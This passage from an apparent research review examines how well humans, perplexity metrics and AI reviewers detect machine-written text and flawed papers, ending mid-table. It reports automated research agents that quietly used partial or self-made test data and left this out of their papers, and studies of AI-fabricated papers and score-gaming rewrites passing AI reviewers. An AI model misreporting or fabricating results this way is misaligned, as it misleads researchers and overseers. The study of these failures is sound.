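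Dyrmishi (2023) released the participants' answers, so it should be possible to check the coding. Until someone does, the study is not good evidence that readers ignore grammar. Reversing the answers wouldn't affect the comparison with LanguageTool, because the 40.6% comes from a separate question about whether the alterations introduced errors.

### A preference that measured features didn't explain

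Readers may also react to something that researchers haven't thought to measure. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. Tabach warned 12 of them, but not the other nine, that an AI detector would analyse their submissions. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. The judges weren't told that all the writers had access to the same chatbot.

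In 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time. Yet the two groups' writing looked similar on every text feature Tabach measured, including vocabulary variety, sentence length, first-person words, hedging and contractions. Both groups also copied heavily from the chatbot. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of one of its answers, the median score was 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the others. Tabach concludes that judges noticed something that methods based on such features don't capture.

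That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. With so few writers, Tabach compared the text features only descriptively, and so could have missed moderate differences between the groups. Perplexity wasn't among the features. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the overall preference for warned writers falls from 54.1% to 52.1%.

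The significance test also treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent, although they involved only 41 pieces of writing. Tabach acknowledges this and plans a more suitable analysis. The small difference between the groups could easily be due to which people happened to be in each group rather than the warning.

The differences between individual pieces are more convincing. Judges chose one piece 29.8% of the time and another 76.5%. Each piece for which Tabach reports figures appeared in about 75 to 115 comparisons, so if judges had chosen at random, nearly all would have scored between 40% and 60%. Judges therefore shared some impression of which pieces sounded human. A good metric could in principle predict that impression, even if the features Tabach measured don't explain it.

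### Novices, experts and changing expectations

The cues people use also depend on their experience. Russell and colleagues collected explanations that help show why their experts did so much better than their novices. Novices treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while experts looked for particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic sentences and structure. Novices expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but experts knew that people make more mistakes. Novices also tended to take any neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to mistake many human articles for AI text.

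Like Jakesch's participants, these novices mistakenly treated unusual wording and faulty grammar as signs of AI. Both habits would tend to make people more suspicious of text with higher perplexity. Experts might well do the opposite, because formulaic writing tends to have low perplexity. If so, perplexity could correlate positively with suspicion among novices and negatively among experts, and mixing the groups could hide both correlations. Russell and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so this remains a prediction.

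The cues experts use can fail too. One expert who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles with no false alarms. On Claude's articles, whose typical words the expert didn't know, the hit rate fell to 80% and the false-alarm rate rose to 30%.

Readers sometimes interpret the same feature in opposite ways. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, studied survey answers from students in Vermont and 6,046 reasons that Wikipedia editors gave for tagging pages as AI-generated. Some students named mistakes as a sign of AI, while others named the absence of mistakes. They also disagreed about whether AI writing was flowery or plain. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) notes that readers may take grammar and fluency as evidence of either a human or an AI author.

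Students commonly associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while Wikipedia editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often suspect a text because it doesn't suit its setting. Neutral prose suits an encyclopaedia article, for example, but not a message from a friend. Both groups often described AI text as "too" or "overly" something, which suggests they were comparing it with what they expected in that setting.

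This explanation is a problem for any metric that doesn't account for context. Even a comparison with honest texts of the same genre wouldn't show whether the tone suited the occasion. The study also doesn't establish how often either group was right, because Morgenstern and colleagues examined people's reasons, not their accuracy.

Reviewers' reasons can also change quickly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of Wikipedia editors' reasons that mentioned a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%. Many editors instead linked to a noticeboard where volunteers coordinate the clean-up of AI text. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, but the shift also appeared when the researchers excluded those three. An editor may still have noticed something odd about the wording before adding the link, but some tags may follow another editor's suspicion, which no score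 calculated from the text alone can measure.

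## How well reviewers recognise generated abstracts

A metric can predict which texts reviewers catch only if the reviewers' verdicts are reasonably stable. Scientific abstracts are a good test of this, because researchers in several fields have run much the same experiment on them since 2023. They take published papers, have a language model write new abstracts for them, and ask specialists which abstracts came from the model. The results have varied widely. In 2023 alone, one group of specialists recognised a third of the generated abstracts, while another was right 93% of the time.

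### Three experiments from 2023

Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, compare their results on urology abstracts with an early experiment by Gao and colleagues. In December 2022, Gao's team gave the newly released ChatGPT the titles of 50 papers from five leading medical journals and asked for an abstract in each journal's style. ChatGPT saw nothing else from the papers, so it made up the results, which made the abstracts deceptive in content as well as authorship. The invented numbers were plausible, and the fake abstracts tended to have large patient groups when the real papers did.

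Four team members used to reading biomedical abstracts each judged 25, knowing that some were real and some generated. They caught 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the originals, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. With only 50 abstracts of each kind, a rough 95% interval for d′ is 1.0 to 2.1. Where fakes are rare, even a 14% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged abstracts are real. A classifier trained on GPT-2's output reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the same material. Under the assumptions behind d′, the reviewers' result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, so the classifier did better, but not by a huge margin.

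The 93% figure comes from Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023), *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*. They had ChatPDF, a tool that runs on GPT-3.5, write abstracts for 30 papers on basic biological research from the rest of each paper. Eight experts, each with at least 16 years of research experience, read the full papers and then judged the abstracts. They were right in 224 of 240 cases. Since 240 is 8 times 30, each expert apparently chose once per paper between the real abstract and the generated one.

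Choosing between two abstracts is easier than judging one alone, because the reviewer only has to decide which is more suspicious. For choices of this kind:

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

The experts' d′ was therefore about 2.1. Gao's reviewers averaged 77% on single abstracts, and by the same formula they would have scored about 86% on pairs. So more than half of the gap between 77% and 93% may come from the difference in task rather than the reviewers or the abstracts.

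Reviewers did much worse in Casal and Kessler's *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?* (2023), which tested 72 reviewers on the editorial boards of leading applied linguistics journals. GPT-4 summarised each part of a published article, then wrote an abstract from the summaries. Each reviewer rated four abstracts, from a pool of eight, on a seven-point scale from "Definitely AI" to "Definitely Human". The reviewers correctly identified 33.7% of the AI abstracts and 44.1% of the human ones.

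The linguists' overall score of 38.9% doesn't show that they did worse than guessing, because Casal and Kessler counted "Not Sure", the midpoint of the scale, as wrong. Someone who chose points on the scale at random would have been right three times in seven, or 43% of the time. If the linguists were unsure about 22% of the abstracts and guessed the rest, they would have reached the same 38.9%. The overall percentages don't separate unsure answers from wrong ones, so d′ can't be calculated from them.

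No reviewer identified all four abstracts. The numbers who identified none, one, two or three are close to those expected from 72 people who each had a 39% chance of identifying each abstract (calculated here). This study therefore shows no sign of the large differences in skill that Russell and colleagues found between people who often write with chatbots and people who don't.

### Why the results differ so much

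Some of the spread in recognition rates comes from differences in what the model was given. With only a title, ChatGPT had no findings to report, and Gao's reviewers described the abstracts they suspected as vague and superficial. A model given the whole paper can include real findings, which should make its abstract harder to recognise as generated.

Cheng's experts did better anyway, probably because they had read the papers too. ChatPDF's abstracts had too little on results and too much on conclusions. In abstracts with three headings, the results sections averaged 66 words, compared with 136 in the originals. Three of ChatPDF's 30 abstracts also had wrong conclusions. Someone who knows the paper can notice a missing or mistaken finding without paying attention to the wording.

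The measured detection rate also depends on which answers reviewers can choose. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 readers with machine-learning expertise whether abstracts were human-written, generated by a language model, or human-written and then edited by one. The study used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Readers labelled only 3 of 33 generated abstracts as generated, a hit rate of 9%, but labelled another 10 as edited. Counting either answer as suspicion raises the hit rate to 39%. By the same measure, they suspected 56% of the unedited human abstracts, although with so few judgements the difference could easily be chance. One reader attributed a generated abstract to "a well educated researcher" who could explain the problem eloquently, so fluency does sometimes help a generated abstract pass as human-written.

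Field could matter too. Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy was only 78% in their earlier study of psychiatry papers, and suggest that basic research was harder for GPT-3.5 to summarise. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the spread comes from the field. In all of them, reviewers knew that some abstracts might be machine-written, which journal referees usually don't know.

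The format of the abstract also affected how Cheng's experts did:

| Format | Experts right | Perplexity, generated | Perplexity, original | Quality of generated (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four headings | 83.8% | 60.6 | 105.2 | 5.46 |
| Three headings | 96.3% | 59.5 | 110.7 | 4.60 |
| No headings | 100% | 47.7 | 165.6 | 4.11 |

The headings seem to have helped the model write more complete abstracts, and the better abstracts were harder to catch. Length may also have been a clue, since without headings the generated abstracts averaged 143 words and the originals 208.

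### Perplexity on the same kind of text

Cheng's table is one of the few sources that give both perplexity and human verdicts for abstracts. Experts were always right about abstracts in the format with the lowest perplexity, the opposite of what would be expected if fluent text were harder to catch. However, the table covers only three formats, each from a single journal. The two formats with headings had almost the same perplexity, yet accuracy differed by more than 12 points. The experts' quality ratings follow their accuracy more closely than perplexity does.

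The commercial detector GPTZero, which uses perplexity along with variation between sentences, did worse than human readers in Cheng's study, where it classified 20 of the 30 generated abstracts as entirely human. It did better than human readers in *Human versus artificial intelligence*, with 90.0% accuracy on abstracts whose origin young academics had trouble identifying.

Perplexity can separate generated from human abstracts very well under favourable conditions. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. Human*, had GPT-3 write abstracts from the titles of about 2,500 papers in biomedicine and computer science. They measured perplexity with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, and labelled abstracts scoring below 2.6 as machine-written. This rule caught 94.9% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the human ones, for an F1 score of 94%. They appear to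 have set the threshold using the same abstracts, so the rule would probably do a little worse on new ones.

Two doctoral students in computer science reached an F1 score of about 75% on a separate set of 20 abstracts, some of them by ChatGPT. Perplexity therefore seems to have been the better detector, but Ma and colleagues don't compare the students' mistakes with the abstracts' perplexity scores. Ma and colleagues also found that abstracts GPT-3 had only polished had much the same perplexity as unedited human ones, so a threshold like theirs would miss most of that editing.

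Nor would one threshold suit every type of model. The abstracts in *Can You Detect the Difference?* came from LLaMA, which writes word by word, and the diffusion model LLaDA. If the scores roughly follow normal curves, a threshold of 30 would have these results (calculated here from the published averages and standard deviations):

| Text | Share flagged as machine-written |
|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 18% |
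| LLaMA, rephrasing an abstract | 99% |
| LLaDA, rephrasing an abstract | 16% |
| LLaMA, writing from a title | 73% |
| LLaDA, writing from a title | 87% |

These figures come from models that always chose their most probable output, and no people judged the abstracts.

Using a different fluency metric can reverse the comparison between human and AI text, as reading ease did for Ji and colleagues' texts. *Comparative analysis of text readability and writing styles* reports median Flesch Reading Ease scores of 17.0 for human abstracts and 11.5 for AI abstracts across 300 texts.

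### Abstracts from newer models

The 2023 detection rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models behind them are obsolete. In April 2026, Hack and colleagues had three much newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, write abstracts for 15 recent urology papers. They gave the models the text of each paper without its title or abstract, and told them not to invent anything. Eight urologists then judged all 45 generated abstracts and the 15 originals, one at a time. The d′ values below are this report's own calculations.

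| Who wrote the abstract | Share judged to be AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 37.6% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.49 |

Across the three models, reviewers correctly labelled 49.3% of AI abstracts, and their d′ was about 0.3. Hack and colleagues conclude that urologists couldn't reliably recognise AI abstracts. But their main test compares that 49.3% with the 62.4% of human abstracts labelled correctly, and the difference shows only that reviewers leaned towards answering "human". A test of whether reviewers could tell the two apart should compare the shares they judged to be AI, which were 49.3% of AI abstracts and 37.6% of human ones. By that comparison, they were slightly able to tell GPT-5.5's abstracts from human ones, but practically unable to with Claude's.

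GPT-5.5's abstracts may have stood out because they contained so many numbers, 66 on average, or about twice as many as the human abstracts. Hack and colleagues suggest that the dense lists of numbers looked mechanical. These abstracts also received the lowest quality ratings. Reviewers' confidence did not predict whether they were right.

Hack also led a similar 2026 experiment on ear, nose and throat abstracts, in which 20 clinicians had an overall accuracy of 44.7%. Claude's abstracts were again among the hardest to recognise, and those by Grok, xAI's model, were by far the easiest. But this time reviewers made more mistakes on the human abstracts than on the AI ones, so which kind specialists misjudge more often can vary by field.

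The obvious explanation for the low recent recognition scores is that models write better now. Cheng's experts rated the quality of generated abstracts at 4.72 out of 10 on average, against 8.09 for the originals, so they may have recognised many of the generated ones by their poor quality. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing*, by contrast, abstracts by ChatGPT and DeepSeek received higher ratings than human ones, particularly for clarity and coherence.

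However, better models don't always fool specialists. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts judged 32 research proposals. They recognised 79% of the AI-written proposals and wrongly flagged 28% of the human ones, a d′ of about 1.4, close to the result for the first ChatGPT abstracts. Experts may find more to object to in a proposal, which has to set out a plan, than in a summary of finished work. The reviewers also had all the proposals together and could compare them. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 classified every proposal correctly, so the texts contained signals that the physicists missed.

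In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) collected 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 on how well people recognise AI-made text, images and voices. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 67% in the 17 studies whose authors doubted that people could beat chance, from 61% to 100% in the six whose authors thought people could, and from 54% to 78% in the rest.

Ramos divides text into media writing, such as posts and conversations, and technical writing, such as reports, application statements and manuscripts. Only two of the 24 text results were significantly above 50%, both for media writing. Hungarian readers identified the source of short narratives 66% of the time, and people in a text conversation were right 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI.

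This doesn't show that specialists can't recognise technical AI text. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, ignoring how many texts each one judged. By that method, a panel of eight would need to be right about 85% of the time to do significantly better than chance, even if each member had read hundreds of texts (this report's calculation). Two raters who identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy therefore don't count as significantly better than guessing. Studies of technical writing tend to use small panels of experts, so this method makes their results less likely to count as significant. Ramos also gives an average accuracy of 58% for application statements and academic texts, weighted by the number of raters, which is a better summary of how accurate the raters were.

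### Which abstracts people miss

None of these results shows whether people are more likely to miss generated abstracts with low perplexity. Testing this would require a perplexity score for each abstract and the share of reviewers who flagged it, and no published study appears to report both. Casal and Kessler give the share for each of their eight abstracts, but they withheld details of the articles to protect the authors. Hack and colleagues published all 60 of their abstracts, so anyone could calculate the perplexities, but they don't report how many urologists flagged each one.

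Gao and colleagues came closest to testing whether automated scores predict what reviewers catch. They compared their classifier's scores for the generated abstracts that reviewers caught with its scores for those they missed, and found no significant difference (p = 0.45). This is consistent with people and metrics detecting different texts, but it is weak evidence. The classifier wasn't a fluency metric, and it gave at least half of the generated abstracts nearly the highest possible score, which left little variation to compare. Only one person judged each generated abstract, so "missed" means only that one reviewer missed it. With about 34 caught and 16 missed, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference.

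Some evidence links the perplexity of an abstract to how referees respond to honest work. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) takes a set of 2,196 conference papers and compares reviews of those whose abstracts had the highest and lowest perplexity. Words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" appeared more often in reviews of the high-perplexity group. Those referees may have been reacting to unfamiliar ideas rather than odd wording, and their hesitation does not necessarily mean they were suspicious of the papers.

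A study that did have both measurements might still find little for perplexity to predict. In Hack's experiment, the urologists agreed with each other no more than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa was −0.009). Kappa limits how well any metric can do. With n reviewers, the highest correlation that a metric could have with their average verdict is roughly:

√(nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ))

A rough 95% interval for the urologists' kappa extends up to about 0.03. At that value, with eight reviewers, even a metric that captured everything about the abstracts that made urologists suspicious could not reach a correlation above about 0.45. If the true kappa is zero, the highest possible correlation is also zero.

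## What reviewers catch in fabricated and flawed papers

Journals ask reviewers whether a paper's methods and results are sound, and rarely ask them to work out who wrote it. A well-written paper can have unsound methods and results. Long before chatbots, researchers tested how well reviewers find such flaws by planting errors in medical papers and counting how many the reviewers reported.

### Errors planted in human-written papers

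In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent a report of a fictitious migraine treatment trial to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added weaknesses to a paper the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three altered papers, one after another, to 607 *BMJ* reviewers.

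| Experiment | Errors planted | Average caught |
|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues (203 reviews) | 10 major, 13 minor | about 34% of major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues (221 reviews) | 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Schroter and colleagues (607 reviewers) | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 of 9 major errors |

The 34% is calculated here from the separate averages for reviewers who recommended acceptance, revision and rejection. In the same experiment, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

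Godlee and colleagues found that hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, made no difference to how well they did. Schroter's team tested training, through either a workshop or a self-taught package. Their 2004 report on the same trial shows that the two trained groups caught an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the second paper, against 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Six months later the benefit had gone. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, but all the papers in the trial were flawed, so it couldn't show whether training makes reviewers harsher on sound papers too.

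None of the three experiments measured false alarms, so they show how many planted errors reviewers reported but not how many of the reviewers' other complaints were mistaken.

Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently catch 29% of the major errors, together they would catch 64% (1 − 0.71³). The real figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to catch the same, easier errors. In Schroter's experiment, the error reviewers caught most often in all three papers was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

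People wrote these papers in ordinary professional prose, and reviewers missed about two-thirds of the serious errors. The experiments included no clumsily written versions, so they don't show whether good prose made the errors harder to catch. But this baseline means reviewers would probably miss most such flaws whoever wrote the paper, so when they miss one in a machine-written paper, its fluency isn't necessarily the reason.

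### One flawed paper at 304 journals

The journalist John Bohannon tried something similar on a much larger scale in *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013). He submitted versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug, with seriously flawed experiments, to 304 open-access journals. By the time he published his results, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. The rest were still considering it or seemed to have closed.

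Many of the submissions may never have reached a reviewer, although the result is often cited as a failure of reviewers. About 60% of the final decisions came with no sign of peer review. Among the 106 journals that did review the paper, about 70% accepted it. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and 16 of those were accepted anyway. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of what reviewers notice.

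The paper also wasn't especially fluent, because Bohannon made sure that its English was grammatical but read like the work of a non-native speaker. A grammar checker would have found few errors, and the paper's perplexity might have been somewhat high, but neither measure would have indicated whether the drug worked. Bohannon submitted only to open-access journals, many of them already suspected of publishing almost anything for a fee, so his results are weak evidence about journals in general.

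### Expert reviews of machine-written research

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Analemma whose language-model agents choose a hypothesis, run experiments and write a paper with no human help. The system produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each.

Fifty-five volunteers, most of them experienced reviewers, wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers. They used the scoring scale of ICLR, a leading AI conference, where 6 out of 10 is the acceptance threshold. The average score was 3.17. About 18% of the scores were 6, and none were higher. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer.

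Reviewers rated the papers' presentation highest, at an average of 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. But presentation was the weakest predictor of the overall score, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.74 for contribution. Each reviewer gave all the scores in their review, so their overall impression of a paper may have inflated all three correlations. Still, competent presentation didn't get many of these papers past the reviewers.

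For an integrity audit, Tang and colleagues also asked reviewers to check each paper against its code, experiment logs and raw results for problems such as invented results or references. Reviewers formally flagged an integrity problem in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers. A language model that sorted the reviewers' comments identified 21 reviews that mentioned fabricated results and 16 that mentioned non-existent citations.

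Tang and colleagues conclude that the most serious failures were "reliably caught". Their figures don't support that. They didn't plant any errors, so nobody knows how many problems the reviewers missed, and the pattern of flags suggests that they missed or disagreed about a lot. If each review had a one-in-six chance of raising a flag (47 out of 282), regardless of the paper, about 42 papers would have received at least one. If reviewers of the same paper had always agreed, the figure would have been about 23. The actual number, 39, is close to what unrelated flags would produce. (These are this report's calculations, from the number of papers with one, two and three reviews.)

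Flags were most common in reviews with the lowest scores, appearing in 43.5% of reviews that gave a 0 but 2.0% of those that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. But a reviewer who finds an invented result will naturally give a low score, and one who doesn't look closely may miss it and give a higher score.

The panel has other limitations. Two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the FARS paper, and reviewers disclosed some help from a language model on about three-quarters of the reviews, mostly with polishing and summarising.

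### Flaws that leave no trace in the manuscript

Sometimes even a careful reviewer can't catch a problem by reading the paper, because the paper leaves out the crucial fact. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found examples in two other automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

In one test, Luo and colleagues gave each system an invented classification task and secretly reversed some of the correct answers in the data. With 30% of the test answers reversed, a program that has learned the true rule perfectly will agree with only about 70% of them, so a score well above 70% suggests that something has gone wrong. Agent Laboratory reported 71% in one run, but its code showed that it had used only part of the test data. In another run, it created its own data. It disclosed neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 made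 similar substitutions in several runs and sometimes left them out of its papers too.

They then tested whether an auditor could identify papers with such methodological problems. The paper alone gave the auditor almost no useful information, and it was right 51% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.48. With the logs and code as well, accuracy rose to 74% and F1 to 0.75. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the two percentages as 53.7% and 81.5%, apparently from a later version of the study.

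The auditor was a language model, so this result doesn't measure what human reviewers catch. People might do better from the paper alone if they know, for example, that a result is implausibly good. But neither people nor models can see an undisclosed change of data in the paper, and no score calculated from the text can measure it. Whether reviewers catch flaws like these probably depends much more on which files they receive than on how the paper reads.

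### Fabricated citations in accepted papers

Reviewers also miss fabricated citations, even though these are much easier to check because anyone can search for the cited work. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that in January 2026 the detection company GPTZero examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another major AI conference. It found at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 papers, each of which should have had at least three reviewers. The conference replied that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper.

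That is true, and 51 papers are only about 1% of those checked. But a reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a false claim about the evidence, and the authors may have failed to check other things too.

Reviewers catch some non-existent references but miss others. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) said in a 2026 statement that reviewers for its annual conference had identified many such references, and that the organisers had rejected those submissions. But during final checks, the organisers found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. Software flagged the possible cases, human experts confirmed them, and the organisers rejected those papers as well.

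These counts don't show what share of fabricated citations reviewers catch. GPTZero looked only at accepted papers, so it couldn't count any that reviewers had caught in rejected papers. ACL's statement doesn't include the number caught earlier. It is also unclear whether reviewers looked up the references and missed the problem, or never looked them up. The second seems more likely, since an invented reference can look normal, with a sensible title, real researchers' names and the usual format.

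### Can an AI reviewer stand in for a human one?

If perplexity is a poor guide to whether reviewers will catch a false claim, a language model that reviews the whole paper might be a better one. It costs far less than a panel of experts, and unlike perplexity, it can respond to a missing control group or a conclusion that doesn't follow. But it is a good proxy only if it finds and misses the same flaws that people do.

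The best evidence in favour is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

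| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

This table also covers mistaken criticisms, which the planted-error experiments left out. Human reviewers make them too, and between about 8% and 21% of their criticisms were wrong or unclear.

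For a proxy, the overlap between reviewers matters more than their quality. Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as a match if they found the same fault in the same part of the paper. On average, an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer raised, and a second human raised 25.8%. So an AI reviewer predicted a person's criticisms about as well as another person did, even though the AI reviews were limited to five points each and the human reviews averaged nearly nine.

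But AI reviewers repeated each other far more than human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues paired individual criticisms from different reviewers and found that about 21% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AI, compared with about 3% when both were human. A panel of three AI reviewers would therefore be a poor imitation of a panel of three people. Together, the three models covered 46.3% of the points that human reviewers raised.

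The figure for humans is less certain than it looks. A language model, GPT-5.4, decided which of the 65,704 pairs matched. In a check against 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of non-matches. Kim and colleagues corrected for its errors with a standard formula:

true share = (share judged to match + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1)

If the true share were about 3%, GPT-5.4 would have judged about 6% of pairs to match, and roughly half of those judgments would be wrong (calculated here). A small error in the 96.8% figure would therefore change the human figure a lot. The much higher figure for AI reviewers is less sensitive to such an error, so the difference between human and AI reviewers is probably real.

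All 82 papers later appeared in leading journals, so most were presumably honest and reasonably sound. The study shows that people and AI models criticise genuine research in partly similar ways, but it doesn't test whether they miss the same fabricated results.

### More errors caught, but also more comments

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) also used planted errors, but with AI reviewers. Litvak put 100 errors, including deletions of important information, into 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The table shows six of the 11 results.

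| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the 10 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Together, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

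The score of 71 out of 100 can't be fairly compared with the third or so of errors that human reviewers caught in the earlier experiments. The papers and errors were different, and GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, while the human reviews in Kim's study averaged about nine. Across all 11 results, ranking the systems by number of comments gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught, except that the top two change places. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell how much of the difference between systems comes from skill and how much from making more comments. A language model also decided which comments matched the planted errors, with only some checking by hand, and a system that makes more comments has more chances of an accidental match.

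No people reviewed the altered papers. Even if they had, the system that caught the most errors wouldn't necessarily have been the best proxy for human reviewers, just as a near-perfect AI detector can't show which texts people will miss. A weaker system that caught much the same errors as people would predict human performance better, though it would be less useful to an editor.

### Scores that change with the wording

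Researchers could also use an AI reviewer's overall score as the proxy, and here the evidence is worse. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores for papers submitted to ICLR 2026, while AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49. Human reviewers disagree too, but not by as much. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which the average scores of two separate committees correlated at about 0.58. (Averages are steadier than single scores, which explains some of the gap.)

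Real reviews showed a smaller difference. Baumann and colleagues used labels from Pangram to identify 21% of the ICLR reviews as AI-generated. For the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average score from human reviews predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for AI-generated reviews. That comparison probably favours the human reviews, because most papers had more human reviews than AI-generated ones and the conference used the scores to make its decisions.

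A researcher who uses a conference's reviews to study what human reviewers catch will now include many reviews that people didn't write.

Baumann and colleagues then tested whether authors could raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. They had language models rewrite 60 papers without new experiments, for about 25 cents each. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. The rewrites mostly changed style, adding cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust", but some added interpretations that the results didn't support.

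This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure soundness. An AI reviewer is supposed to improve on perplexity by responding to content, but part of its score evidently depends on wording. The study didn't test whether human reviewers would also have raised their scores by a similar amount. If they would have, the AI scores could still be a good proxy for human judgment, but they were misleading if people would have ignored the changes.

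FARS also reports that an automated reviewer from Stanford gave the same papers an average score of 5.00, while human reviewers gave them an average of 3.23. Tang and colleagues call the automated reviewer more lenient, but it gave only 1.8% of the papers a 6 or more, compared with 11.4% for human reviewers. It seems to have given most papers middling scores, so its average was higher even though it rated few papers as good. Subtracting a fixed amount from its scores therefore wouldn't reproduce the human scores.

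### Fabricated papers and a disputed percentage

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers that reported experiments nobody had run, then had three older OpenAI models review them. To decide which scores counted as acceptance, they ran the same reviewers on 200 real ICLR submissions and set two thresholds. The stricter one was meant to accept about 32% of real papers, the conference's own acceptance rate. The looser one was the score at which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance.

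Across the six sets of fabricated papers, 32% to 67% passed the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% passed the looser one, so the AI reviewers generally treated them at least as well as real submissions. When the model o3 noted a possible integrity problem, it still gave the paper an acceptable score 26% to 52% of the time.

The maximum acceptance rate is 82% in this preprint but 18% in the abstract that Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) published with the ACL conference version. The reason isn't documented, but the most likely explanation is a mistake in the abstract. The two abstracts are otherwise almost identical in wording, and 18% matches none of the preprint's acceptance rates. It equals 100% minus 82%, so it could be the share of papers rejected. A maximum of 18% would also be well below the 32% acceptance rate for real papers, which would hardly support the abstract's claim of "systematic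 vulnerabilities". A copy of the *BadScientist* abstract on the NeurIPS website has a blank where the number should be, which suggests an earlier problem with the figure. A corrected experiment could also have produced the lower number, so until the authors explain the difference, 82% is best treated as the preprint's result rather than a settled one.

Jiang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether papers were fabricated, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. The table gives the results for o3, with d′ calculated for this report.

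| Task given to o3 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
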